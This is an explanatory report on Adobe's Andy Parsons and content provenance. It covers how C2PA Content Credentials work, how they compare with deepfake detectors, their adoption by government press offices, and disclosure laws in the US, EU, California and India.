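# Andy Parsons on provenance policy, legislation and government adoption

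## Who Andy Parsons is and why Parsons prefers provenance to detection

Andy Parsons is Global Head of Content Authenticity at Adobe, the American software company that makes Photoshop. Parsons works on provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, video or sound recording. The word comes from the art trade, and Parsons likes to point out that nobody would buy a Picasso without good proof of what it was. Adobe and its partners have built a technical counterpart to that proof called Content Credentials, which consist of cryptographically signed provenance information attached to a media file.

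Parsons has promoted provenance to governments as well as to camera makers and newsrooms, asking officials to put credentials on their own media and to write disclosure rules for everyone else. These requests rest on Parsons's judgment that proving what is genuine works better than trying to catch what is fake. Parsons has also asked for artists to have a right to sue over AI impersonation.

Parsons worked in software before Adobe. *Andy Parsons*, a biography on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists work at Workframe, a project-management company for commercial architecture, as chief technology officer at McKinsey Academy, and at Happify, a digital health platform that Parsons co-founded.

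### Adobe, the CAI and C2PA

Parsons works across three organisations that outsiders easily confuse. Adobe is a company with products to sell. It also runs the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership group whose members endorse the idea of provenance and for whom Parsons's team writes open-source code. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the standards body that publishes the technical specification, which anyone may build on, including Adobe's competitors.

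Parsons made these distinctions at the start of a talk in March 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*, the CAI had just passed about 1,000 members, while C2PA was a small group, some of whom spent more than 15 hours a week in standards meetings. Parsons (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, put the CAI's membership at more than 2,000 that November, and a later conference profile, Informa's *Andy Parsons*, puts it above 5,000. C2PA has also gained major members, including TikTok, which joined its steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA's announcement.

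Parsons also sits on that committee, according to *Andy Parsons (Adobe/C2PA)*, a speaker profile from the picture-agency association CEPIC, so it helps to check whose position a given statement represents. The 2023 Senate submission, the fullest account of Parsons's reasoning, is in Adobe's name.

### How a credential works

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software assembles statements, which C2PA calls assertions: details of the camera, a thumbnail, and some hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the image data. Even a slight change to the data produces a different string, so the hash ties the record to that one picture. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the software then lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim, and embeds the whole package, called the manifest, in the image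 file.

Signing requires a private cryptographic key, and a certificate links the key to its holder. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, which secure websites also use, because its design favors established technology over new inventions. If an editor later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program records the change and adds its own signature.

A reader who finds the picture online clicks on a small icon. Software verifies the signature and its certificate, then tests the assertions. A panel shows facts such as who made the picture and whether generative AI was used. If somebody has altered the image without making a new record, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

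A successful check shows only that the provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and has not been tampered with. C2PA says in its explainer that it does not judge whether the data is "true", although the phrase "content authenticity" might suggest otherwise. Parsons made the same point at CSIS with a photograph that Ron Haviv took during the Bosnian war, smuggled out in the 1990s and later scanned on a device that supports the standard. Parsons said the resulting record could establish what the file was and who was responsible for it, but "not necessarily what's depicted". A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. Adobe was less precise in its submission to the Senate, where it wrote of helping creators "prove what's true".

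The core C2PA standard no longer includes identity information, so it does not establish who the author is. A publisher that wants its name on a picture to be verifiable needs an additional specification. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs the provenance committee of the press-technology body IPTC, warned that "C2PA alone is insufficient" for media organisations, the IPTC reported.

Taking a screenshot loses the manifest because it creates a new file that copies what is on the display but none of the metadata. Parsons said in IT Brief Australia's interview *Adobe's Andy Parsons discusses efforts to combat disinformation* (2024) that people often ask about this. To address it, Adobe supplements the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark is an imperceptible signal in the image that software can read and use to find a stored copy of the credential. Software computes the fingerprint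 from the image's visible content, without changing the image, and searches a database for a match.

Either route can lead from a screenshot back to the original record, but only if someone stored that record in the cloud, as Parsons told the Senate. In the same document, he describes the information as travelling with content "wherever it goes", then asks Congress to require this, since platforms may strip the metadata.

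### The argument against detection

The Senate submission was for a forum on elections and democracy, a year before the 2024 presidential election. Its examples were a fake video of President Zelensky ordering Ukrainian troops to surrender and a fake picture, which moved markets, of an explosion at the Pentagon. Earlier efforts against such material had concentrated on detection software, which inspects a file and estimates whether it is fake. Parsons wrote that "detection is not the answer" because detectors misclassify too much for the public to rely on them, and their verdicts often come too late to retract the lie, after millions of people have seen and believed it.

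The submission gave no error rates, but researchers have since tested detectors on much better fakes than those of 2023. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public, made 2,420 imitations with seven recent video generators, and ran nine published detectors on the clips. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The nine detectors had scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an older collection of manipulated faces. On the new clips they scored between 44.0% and 69.7%, and the detector that had come first on the old collection scored 49.8%.

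People also did badly. The volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes.

These results fit Parsons's prediction, but all nine detectors had been trained on a dataset published in 2019. Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best one on clips from one newer generator. Its score on videos from Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, even though the new training data included no Veo 3.1 clips. Its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%, and retraining on a different generator's clips lowered its average. Much of the failure therefore comes from outdated training data, which developers can replace. But the public can't easily tell how outdated a given detector is, or which generator made a particular clip.

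Paid products vary even more widely. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 100 still images chosen to be hard, 79 of them fake. The best product was right 96% of the time and the worst 41%, while calling every image fake would have scored 79%. Even the best product wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine photographs. A newsroom with a forensic specialist could probably work with that error rate, but a platform seems unlikely to show such verdicts to the public without further checks. Parsons's case holds up fairly well on error rates.

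The complaint about lateness is weaker. A platform can run a detector when a user uploads a video, before anyone else has seen it, so the delay depends on when the platform checks. Evidence that waiting makes the task harder does help Parsons. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to generated videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies as people share them on social media. Across five set-ups of AI models trained for detection, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

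These arguments don't show that provenance can do what detection fails to do. Someone who makes a fake to deceive people can leave the credential off, and provenance then offers no protection, as Deshmukh and colleagues object. Parsons largely accepts this. Parsons told IT Brief Australia that the aim is "to empower good actors", who want to show that their work is authentic.

This approach depends on how people treat a picture with no credential. Parsons expects that once important news normally arrives with provenance, viewers will be suspicious of pictures that lack it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, feared the reverse, that platforms which label some content could falsely reassure users about the rest. Parsons offered the Senate no evidence on the point, and had told the CSIS audience earlier that year that the social effects were not yet understood. Until most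 honest material carries credentials, a viewer can infer very little from a missing one. Adobe has also continued to work on detection. Adobe Research noted in August 2026, when it introduced its own forensic experts, that "not all images have their provenance attached."

The submission also argued against labels that indicate only that AI was used. For example, a candidate might use AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. The handshake still happened, and an "AI" label would not help anyone decide whether to trust the picture. Credentials would instead list the edits, and they would be opt-in, so anyone who feared reprisals could leave them off.

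Some of Adobe's labelling is no longer opt-in. Photoshop 2027, released in November 2026, automatically adds legally required C2PA labels when someone uses certain generative tools, and users cannot turn the labels off, according to anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). The New York Times has told its freelance photographers to avoid that version on assignment because its AI features may lead to metadata that identifies their photographs as AI-generated. The handshake problem therefore also occurs with C2PA, the format Parsons offered as the remedy.

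### Adobe's commercial interest

Adobe gains if provenance becomes normal, and Parsons has been open about it. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Parsons told the advertising trade site BestMediaInfo that the subject was "of great interest for Adobe" (Kumar, 2026, *As synthetic media goes viral, advertisers push for tamper-proof trust signals*). Adobe has a business around its Marketing Cloud, software that large brands use to run and measure campaigns, and Parsons said "trust, authenticity, and brand protection are key themes within it". Parsons added that the advertising group Publicis also sits on C2PA's steering committee. Slides from Adobe's customer webinar *Building Trust with Customers in the Age of AI* (2026) list Parsons as presenter of a segment called "Content Authenticity for Enterprise".

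Adobe has a second interest in provenance because it sells image generation, which the Senate submission mentions without describing it as an interest. Customers had made more than 3 billion images with its Firefly model in eight months, and a policy of documenting AI use suits such a company far better than a policy of restricting it. However, Adobe does not charge for the standard or the CAI's code, and it released its TrustMark watermark as open source when, Parsons says, it could have patented it, so rivals can use all three. It is sensible to discount Parsons's estimate of how much provenance will achieve, since that claim benefits Adobe's sales and has the least evidence behind it.

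### Appearances before policymakers

Parsons has made the case to officials and legislators on several occasions:

- **March 2023, Washington.** A demonstration at CSIS, in the week of the Summit for Democracy, with C2PA's chair and an executive of the provenance company Truepic.
- **8 November 2023, US Senate.** The written statement to the AI Insight Forum, which also asked Congress to sign its own media and recommended legislation on campaign content and platforms.
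- **February 2026, New Delhi.** The India AI Impact Summit, where an official of India's IT ministry, Deepak Goyal, said that the government's concern was the amplification of synthetic media.
- **5 March 2026, Capitol Hill.** A panel at the Capitol Visitor Center, which ITIF and C2PA organised together.

The organisers first planned the Capitol Hill event for 5 November 2025, with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, as keynote speakers, according to Copyright Alliance's *ITIF Event on Distinguishing Between 'Real' and AI/Synthetic Media* (2025). They then postponed it. The advance notice for the new date, ITIF's *Context Matters* (2026), still listed Obernolte as a keynote speaker. The page that ITIF revised afterwards offers a video but no transcript, and lists only a moderator and five panellists. One panellist was a retired FBI image expert,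 and the other four, including Parsons, came from Adobe, Google, Qualcomm and Truepic, which all already backed the technology.

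## Putting Content Credentials on government media

Parsons's first request covers only what a government itself publishes, so a government can meet it without regulating anybody. In November 2023, Parsons recommended to the Senate that the House and Senate require provenance on their own digital content, under the heading "Set an example through adoption". Parsons expects viewers to become suspicious of unsigned news eventually, but they must first learn that tools for checking it exist. Official media would give them an early chance to get used to credentials.

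Parsons had made a similar appeal in March 2023, telling the CSIS audience that "all of government" had a role in adopting the technology. When Adobe later launched a free app for signing images, Parsons said in Capital Brief's *'There is no silver bullet'* that it would be "very powerful" for the Australian government or the Australian Electoral Commission to sign its content. Viewers may assume from a logo and a British accent that a clip comes from the BBC, but a signature would let them verify it.

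Adobe's government relations staff give US state legislators much the same advice. In *Provenance*, a set of slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Brooke (2024) urged governments to adopt credentials themselves and to make the public aware of harmful synthetic media. Brooke also wanted them to encourage AI developers, online platforms and phone makers to build provenance into their products.

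A signature lets a journalist or a suspicious citizen check whether a picture came from the ministry whose logo it carries. This can work even if few people check, provided they publicise the fakes. Parsons's hope of teaching the public to look for credentials is much harder to fulfil, because large numbers of people would have to notice them.

### What a press office has to do

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on Content Credentials in January 2025 (ASD's ACSC, 2025). The guidance is introductory and leaves out the technical details of secure implementation. C2PA published a more practical manual, *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), in July 2026.

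An office must first choose which media to sign. Pictures of senior officials are a sensible start, because impersonators have most to gain from faking them. The NSA and its partners argue that if someone consistently signs their media, a fake picture of them becomes harder to pass off as real. If a minister's office signs only half of its photographs, an unsigned fake looks like the other half. An office that can't sign everything should therefore tell the public exactly what it does sign. The agencies leave open whether an office should sign only the older files it has already published or its whole archive.

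The office also needs a certificate to sign with. When a reader checks a file, the result is "valid" if nobody has tampered with it, and "trusted" if the signer is also on a list C2PA maintains. An early version of the specification let people issue certificates to themselves and still pass as trusted sources, a flaw C2PA has since corrected. The simplest route is to buy a product that has passed C2PA's conformance programme, which checks that products follow the standard and meet its security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and C2PA warned buyers that other vendors were queuing.

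A picture with a "trusted" result may not have come from the government, because the certificate may belong to the software product. Before buying, an office should check whether citizens who click the icon will see the ministry's name.

A government office can sign a file when the camera takes the picture, during editing, or just before publication. Signing at capture preserves the most history but requires a camera that can sign. In January 2025, only Leica, of the five camera makers on the agencies' list, had signing cameras on general sale. Signing just before publication is easier but leaves the earlier history unrecorded. It still shows that the office released that file, which is enough to counter most impersonations. C2PA suggests asking vendors whether their software signs automatically, so that staff don't have to remember to turn signing on.

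Next, the credential has to survive the office's own systems. The NSA and its partners call this the first step for any organisation, and warn that it may be a "significant challenge" for some. Storage systems, publishing software, and every supplier and subcontractor that handles the file must preserve the metadata. Re-exporting the file just once through the wrong program can remove the credential. The agencies also recommend keeping the originals in a secure, preferably read-only, store. A watermark or fingerprint can then be used to match a copy that has lost its credential to the original. C2PA calls credentials backed by both a watermark and a fingerprint "durable".

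Finally, readers have to see the credential. An office can add the icon to its website with free code, and C2PA recommends putting a plain-language explanation next to the icon because most people will not know what it means.

A picture is most likely to lose its credentials after it leaves the office's website. The US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, faced this problem in a pilot that *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks*, from the watermarking company Digimarc, announced in May 2025. Fake videos of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians had circulated early that year. Most of the embassy's Guinean audience came through Facebook, which removed credentials from files. The embassy therefore worked with Digimarc to add an invisible watermark as well, mainly to pictures of diplomats and officials. A visible notice on each picture directed people to a page where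 they could check it.

Checking a picture took some effort because people mostly used phones, which can't scan their own screens or easily run the browser extensions that work on a computer. A Guinean who saw a picture on Facebook had to download it, open the embassy's page and upload it there. Dom Guinard of Digimarc admitted in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* that this was "not the best user experience". The page did show whether the picture came from the embassy, which a general checking tool may not. As evidence of success, Guinard cited "positive comments" on the embassy's social media but gave no count of how many people had used the page.

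Governments also have to decide what to tell people about unsigned pictures. C2PA, like Parsons, favours suspicion, and advises treating a missing credential "cautiously". The NSA and its partners were more careful: "Lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy." People may leave this information out for privacy, or because their equipment does not support it. The agencies' advice is better for a government that has signed only part of its own output, because C2PA's advice would cast doubt on the rest.

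### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, nine days before Parsons's Senate statement. Parsons welcomed it and described it as "Requiring federal agencies to use provenance to label the content they create". The text of section 4.5 in the Federal Register (2023) is weaker than that. It set out three steps:

1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department had to report to the White House on existing standards and tools for tracking provenance, labelling synthetic content and detecting it.
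2. Within 180 days of that report, Commerce had to develop guidance on the tools, in coordination with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.
3. Within another 180 days, OMB had to issue guidance to agencies on "labeling and authenticating" the content they produce or publish.

The council that writes federal purchasing rules also had to consider amending them to take account of the guidance.

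None of this obliged an agency to sign a photograph. Section 4.5 did not mention Content Credentials, and it left OMB to decide whether to write a firm duty into its guidance. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the order "falls short of requiring" agencies to use the technology, in an article that TRAILS, a university research institute, republished as *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*. Parsons's reading was understandable, because the White House had said that "federal agencies will use these tools" and a senior official had told reporters that the administration planned to work with C2PA. But that promise was not legally binding, and it proved easy to abandon.

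The first step led to a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June, according to its *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks, submitted one. The resulting report, NIST AI 100-4, is an overview of technical approaches and places no duty on agencies. The NSA and its partners refer readers to it for a broader survey of provenance techniques than their own. They also cite the report and Jenks's comment as sources on the progress of the C2PA specification, which was then on a fast track to become an international standard, ISO 22144.

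OMB's guidance to agencies would have been due around 21 June 2025 if every office had used all the time it was allowed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the instruction to OMB lapsed about five months before that deadline. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, places the revocation among the administration's early moves against regulation.

Work on provenance continued elsewhere in the government. Edwards (2025), in *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*, reported that the NSA released its guidance at the end of January, after the revocation, but then took down the press release announcing it. The guidance itself stayed online, and the Department of Defense relied on it in *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction that took effect on 28 July. The instruction states that durable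 credentials "should be placed" on the department's visual information, whether or not anyone used generative AI to make it, and links to the NSA guidance.

The instruction applies "to the extent possible" and calls signing "a good practice", so a military press office that lacks the software can still publish unsigned pictures. But it is closer to what Parsons described in 2023 than anything in Biden's order, because it tells one very large department to put credentials on ordinary photographs as well as synthetic ones.

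### Which governments have signed their media

Local and state bodies came first. Jenks told the CSIS audience in March 2023 that C2PA had used Mecklenburg County, a local government, as its example when it first presented the technology. Parsons's example was the communications office of the Democrats in the California Assembly, which was attaching credentials to all the photographs it took and published. He showed a picture of Assembly member Evan Low with the icon in the corner. The office already used Photoshop, so it could sign its photographs without buying a separate system. Parsons said the credentials were helping the office build trust with citizens but offered no measurement of this. The example also covers only one party's office.

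The largest known adopter is the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), which supplies military photographs and video to the press and public. In September 2024, Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* announced that the Defense Department had become the first federal agency to use Content Credentials, on images on the DVIDS website. Visitors could click an icon to see when and where a picture was taken. Adobe also expected the department to use the credentials internally to verify images it had gathered.

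In December 2023, five weeks after Parsons asked Congress to sign its own media, Senator Gary Peters introduced the *Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023*, which dealt with the Pentagon's media instead. It proposed a training course for military public affairs staff and a pilot to test open provenance standards on photographs and videos that DVIDS releases. Congress put a course and pilot into that year's defence act, as a follow-up bill from June 2024 confirms. *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, dates the act to 22 December 2023. Because the pilot was written into law, revoking Biden's order did not end it.

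Peters's bill would have produced evidence of effectiveness, which is missing elsewhere. It required the agency that runs DVIDS to develop ways to measure how well the pilot worked and to report to the armed services committees of both chambers by 1 January 2026, recommending whether to make the pilot permanent. The pilot was to end on 1 January 2027. Adobe's announcement contains no figures on how many visitors clicked on the icon or whether doing so made them trust the pictures more.

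In December 2025, Peters and Senator Joni Ernst introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon assess provenance standards and adopt them "as appropriate". The bill would have required a roadmap by 1 June 2026, but it was still in committee that month, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

It is unclear whether DVIDS still signs new pictures. C2PA presented it as a working example in July 2026, but linked to only one photograph, of California's governor at the launch of a debris-removal programme. In March 2026, DVIDS's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained how to download pictures and who owns the copyright, but did not mention credentials. A press officer who wants to copy the DVIDS model should first download several recent pictures and check them for credentials.

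The newest adopter is the British government. On 6 October 2026 its Government Communications service, part of the Cabinet Office, announced that it would test credentials on "some of our digital content" over the following few weeks. It said citizens, journalists and fact-checkers would be able to upload an item to a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect to see who created it, whether someone had edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

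The announcement came at the start of the trial, so it contained no results. It also didn't specify which departments or kinds of content were included. Someone who finds a supposed government picture with no credential therefore can't tell whether it is a fake, a real picture from outside the trial, or a signed picture that lost its credential on social media. Publishing a list of the accounts and types of media in the trial would remove some of that doubt with very little effort.

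## Writing a disclosure law: what to require and what to leave to choice

A government can sign its own photographs just by instructing its staff, but a law for everyone else must settle who attaches provenance, who keeps it attached and how much it discloses. Parsons took a position on all three questions in the 2023 Senate statement. The European Union, California and India have since passed rules that differ from what Parsons asked for in ways that matter for drafting the next law.

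### Who must attach provenance

Parsons wanted to start with election campaigns and recommended that Congress consider requiring them to use Content Credentials in their online communications, so that voters would "know to be skeptical" of campaign material without credentials. Federal bodies such as the Election Assistance Commission would publish guidelines encouraging state and local governments to do the same.

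Adobe had already taken this request to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, in response to a petition that the advocacy group Public Citizen filed in July 2023. Federal law already prohibits certain fraudulent misrepresentation by candidates, and Public Citizen wanted a regulation confirming that the prohibition covers deliberately false AI-generated content. Under its proposal, as the FEC summarised it, a campaign could avoid the penalties by stating clearly that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real.

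Adobe's request was much broader. The company wanted Content Credentials, "or similar provenance technology", in all federal campaign materials and advertising, including material made without AI.

On 19 September 2024 the commission voted not to open a rulemaking and instead adopted an interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban covers AI-generated communications, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It reasoned that the ban was already "technology neutral", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. The commission did not require disclaimers on ads made with generative AI, as fifty-two members of Congress had asked it to do. A campaign can therefore face penalties after it publishes a fraudulent fake, but no federal campaign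 has to give voters anything they could check before then.

Adobe also lobbied the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters. Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch* reported that the company met with staff of two commissioners in August 2024 to support a proposed rule on AI disclosure in political advertisements. Adobe wanted the rule to incorporate Content Credentials.

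Campaigns are a reasonable group to start with. There are relatively few of them, they publish in their own names, and they want voters to know which messages are theirs. If every campaign had to sign everything it published, a missing credential would be good evidence that an advertisement was forged. It would be much weaker evidence that a supposed leak or a bystander's phone video was fake, because no voter would expect the campaign to have signed those, so a forger could use one of these formats instead.

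### Who must keep it attached

A campaign that obeys such a law could still appear to have broken it if a platform strips the metadata when the campaign uploads an advertisement. Voters would then see an unsigned advertisement, the kind Parsons wants them to be sceptical of. Parsons therefore also asked Congress to "require carrying provenance wherever it goes", and Adobe made the same recommendation to the FEC. This preservation duty would fall on platforms. Watermarks can help recover a lost record, but only for someone who looks for it.

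Parsons sounded less certain in New Delhi in February 2026. After noting that many social media platforms strip metadata, Parsons said "Legislation may help here. We'll see", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Responsible AI in India Leadership Ethics & Global Impact part1_2* (2026).

California has come closest to the original request. Its AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 by the bill AB 853, requires AI developers, large platforms and makers of devices such as cameras to support and preserve provenance data. This summary is from WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence and contributed to the bill. The data covers the system that made the content but excludes personal information about the content's creator. The amendment does not require visible labels.

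As enacted, the amended law applies to AI developers from August 2026, to large platforms from January 2027 and to new capture devices from 2028. The part that most resembles Parsons's preservation duty has not yet started.

The EU largely lets platforms and search engines choose whether to keep the metadata on AI-generated content. Its code of practice for AI companies, published in June 2026, encourages signatories that run these services to keep it but does not require them to. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, a platform that only spreads other people's content does not take on the labelling duties of those who use AI to make it.

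A platform could preserve all provenance metadata and never show its users an icon. Adobe tells its customers that platforms decide whether and how to display this information. A legislator who wants voters to see provenance therefore has to require platforms to display it as well as keep it.

### Providers and deployers under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides disclosure duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Adobe is a provider when it offers its Firefly image generator, and a campaign that uses Firefly to make a realistic picture of an opponent is a deployer.

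Providers must add machine-readable marks to their systems' output so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text is under human review and editorial responsibility.

The deployers' duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of new systems had to comply from the same day, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Reed Smith reports that providers must have an interoperable way of detecting watermarks by 2 February 2027. Nobody has to retroactively label images, audio or video generated before August 2026.

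The practical detail is in the code itself. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, found that no single marking technique currently meets the Act's requirements for most online content. They therefore ask providers for two layers:

- **Signed metadata.** Where the file format allows it, the provider records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It signs and time-stamps the record so that tampering is evident.
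- **An imperceptible watermark.** The provider adds one to everything except very short text.

Providers may add fingerprinting or keep a log of outputs, but these measures are not enough on their own. Providers must also offer a tool that checks for their marks, and it must generally be free. Small providers may charge for very heavy use, but journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access.

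This is close to the design Adobe promotes, in which a watermark backs up a signed credential. Bontcheva and colleagues also share some of Parsons's doubts about detection. They judged that forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked files, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards, and made the use of these detectors optional.

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026, so signatories can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow it. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

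### The handshake photograph under different rules

Parsons told the Senate that most content would soon contain some AI-generated pixels. If that happens, a bare "AI" label will appear on nearly everything and distinguish very little. The Senate statement's example of a candidate shaking hands with voters is a good test of the alternatives, because the meeting was real and AI only removed distractions from the background.

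If a rule required an AI label with no further detail, her photograph would carry the same notice as an invented picture of her with voters she never met. An opponent could cite the label as a reason to doubt that the meeting took place.

Under a provenance rule, the credential would list the edit and who signed it. Parsons also described a website where viewers could compare the edited picture with the original, which would settle most questions about the handshake. Without the original, the list of edits is less informative, because "object removal" could describe deleting a litter bin or a row of protesters, and only deleting the protesters changes what voters learn from the picture.

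Article 50 deals with the problem by exempting some edits. A provider need not mark the output if its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Deleting the litter bin from the photograph is probably exempt, but deleting the protesters probably is not, because it changes the meaning of the scene.

If the exemption does not apply, a provider that follows the code must record that AI manipulated the picture. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the type of edit as well, such as object removal, but this is optional. So the compulsory part of the European record is little more informative than the AI label Parsons criticised.

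The campaign has a separate duty as deployer, but only if the picture is a deepfake. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Reed Smith describes them, that depends on whether the content falsely appears authentic, given its message, its context and what the audience expects. In advertising, a product shown against an AI-generated background is outside the rule, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. On that reasoning, the tidied handshake probably needs no visible label, while a picture with extra supporters added probably does.

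Of these approaches, the European exemption treats innocent edits best, because it depends on whether the meaning changed. But someone has to decide whether each edit is substantial, and software makers have an obvious reason to label too much if they could be fined for labeling too little.

In Photoshop, for example, Adobe says the metadata it now attaches automatically may include the application, the AI model, the date, and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified it. That last distinction would help the candidate, because it separates her photograph from a complete invention. But Adobe's list does not include the individual edits. Photoshop also adds the metadata in the background, so a photographer might not notice.

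The New York Times objected to this. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* reports that the newspaper emailed freelance photographers in November 2026 to warn that Photoshop 2027 uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that a spokesperson confirmed the restriction. The new version's Remove tool can delete an object's shadow and reflection along with the object, much like the edit in Parsons's example.

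It is unclear which tools worried The New York Times. Adobe says the labels apply only to generative tools, not to its traditional AI-powered features. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), suggested that they might now also apply to older options, such as automated selection. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by 24 November.

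A wrong label can do more harm to a newspaper than to most users. The Times has told readers that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, beyond small colour adjustments. A label wrongly identifying one of its pictures as AI-generated would look like proof that it had broken that promise. Lawmakers could easily reduce the risk by requiring editing software to warn users before an edit triggers a permanent label, and to record what the edit was.

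### Opt-in credentials and compulsory ones

The Senate statement describes credentials as opt-in and, a page later, calls for Congress to require campaigns to use them. These positions are more compatible than they look, because a campaign speaks publicly and in its own name and so has little claim to the anonymity Parsons wanted to protect. A duty to preserve credentials also leaves signing voluntary, since it applies only after someone has chosen to attach one.

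An October 2024 report in IT Brief Australia is harder to reconcile with Parsons's other statements. It said Adobe did not believe legislation was "strictly necessary", but that is the reporter's wording. The direct quotation from Parsons is milder: "Legislation can help get us to a better place", above all on transparency. In New Delhi, Parsons similarly called regulation "a catalyst for good practices", after joking about being "a mere engineer" and unqualified to discuss policy.

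Adobe may think that the market will eventually spread credentials and that laws would speed this up. That would explain the softer language, but it does not fit the preservation duty very well. Parsons asked for that duty because platforms were free to strip metadata, and he still described stripping as a problem more than two years later. For an official choosing among these requests, preservation has the strongest case for compulsion, because platforms have to do the work of keeping credentials while much of the benefit goes to other people.

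The laws in Europe and California that require labels for generative AI go further than anything in the Senate statement. They set requirements for Adobe's own products, while Parsons had asked for requirements on campaigns and platforms.

Even where credentials are voluntary, people who refuse them may be believed less. Someone who films police violence may leave out provenance for fear of being identified, and if the public has learned to distrust unsigned video, viewers may dismiss genuine evidence. Parsons anticipated part of this problem. He said that creators could limit what they disclosed or attach nothing, and that their level of transparency would affect how far readers trusted them. In his words, "that choice will be up to the creator".

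This reply leaves the acknowledged burden on the witness, and a witness who risks arrest does not have much of a choice. California's approach is better because it focuses on facts about the system and excludes personal information. A phone could record that a camera captured the video without recording whose phone it was. This protects people only if the technical data cannot be traced back to them, and legislators should ask for evidence of that before making any of the data compulsory.

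### India's broad mandate

India has put much more of the burden on platforms. Its ministry of electronics and IT announced new rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio and visual content created or altered by computer so that it appears real, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

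Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or other provenance markers, including a unique identifier. They must not let anyone remove these markers. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the content they confirm is synthetic. The same rules cut the deadline for obeying a government or court order from 36 hours to three.

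Parsons was in New Delhi that month and welcomed the Indian rules as an example of regulation that encourages good practice. On another panel, Parsons called C2PA a "foundational technology" but "not a silver bullet", according to ThePrint's *‘Tech-agnostic’ but stricter* (2026). A technology industry representative on the panel agreed that it was a good start, and suggested phasing in compliance because of India's scale and its variety of devices and languages. A ministry official said that any labelling system had to be "transparent, understandable, interoperable and immutable".

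Content Credentials alone do not meet the last of those requirements, because a screenshot removes the metadata. A watermark lasts longer, but engineers cannot currently guarantee a permanent marker, even if a law requires one.

WITNESS had criticised the draft of these rules in November 2025. It argued that the definition of synthetic content was so broad that it could cover AI-assisted captions and translations, and that platforms would remove lawful work to protect themselves. It said journalists and activists with few resources would suffer most, because they rely on such tools and on platforms to publish. The draft also required a label covering 10 percent of the picture. WITNESS wanted the government to replace this label with an icon or similar mark pointing to provenance metadata.

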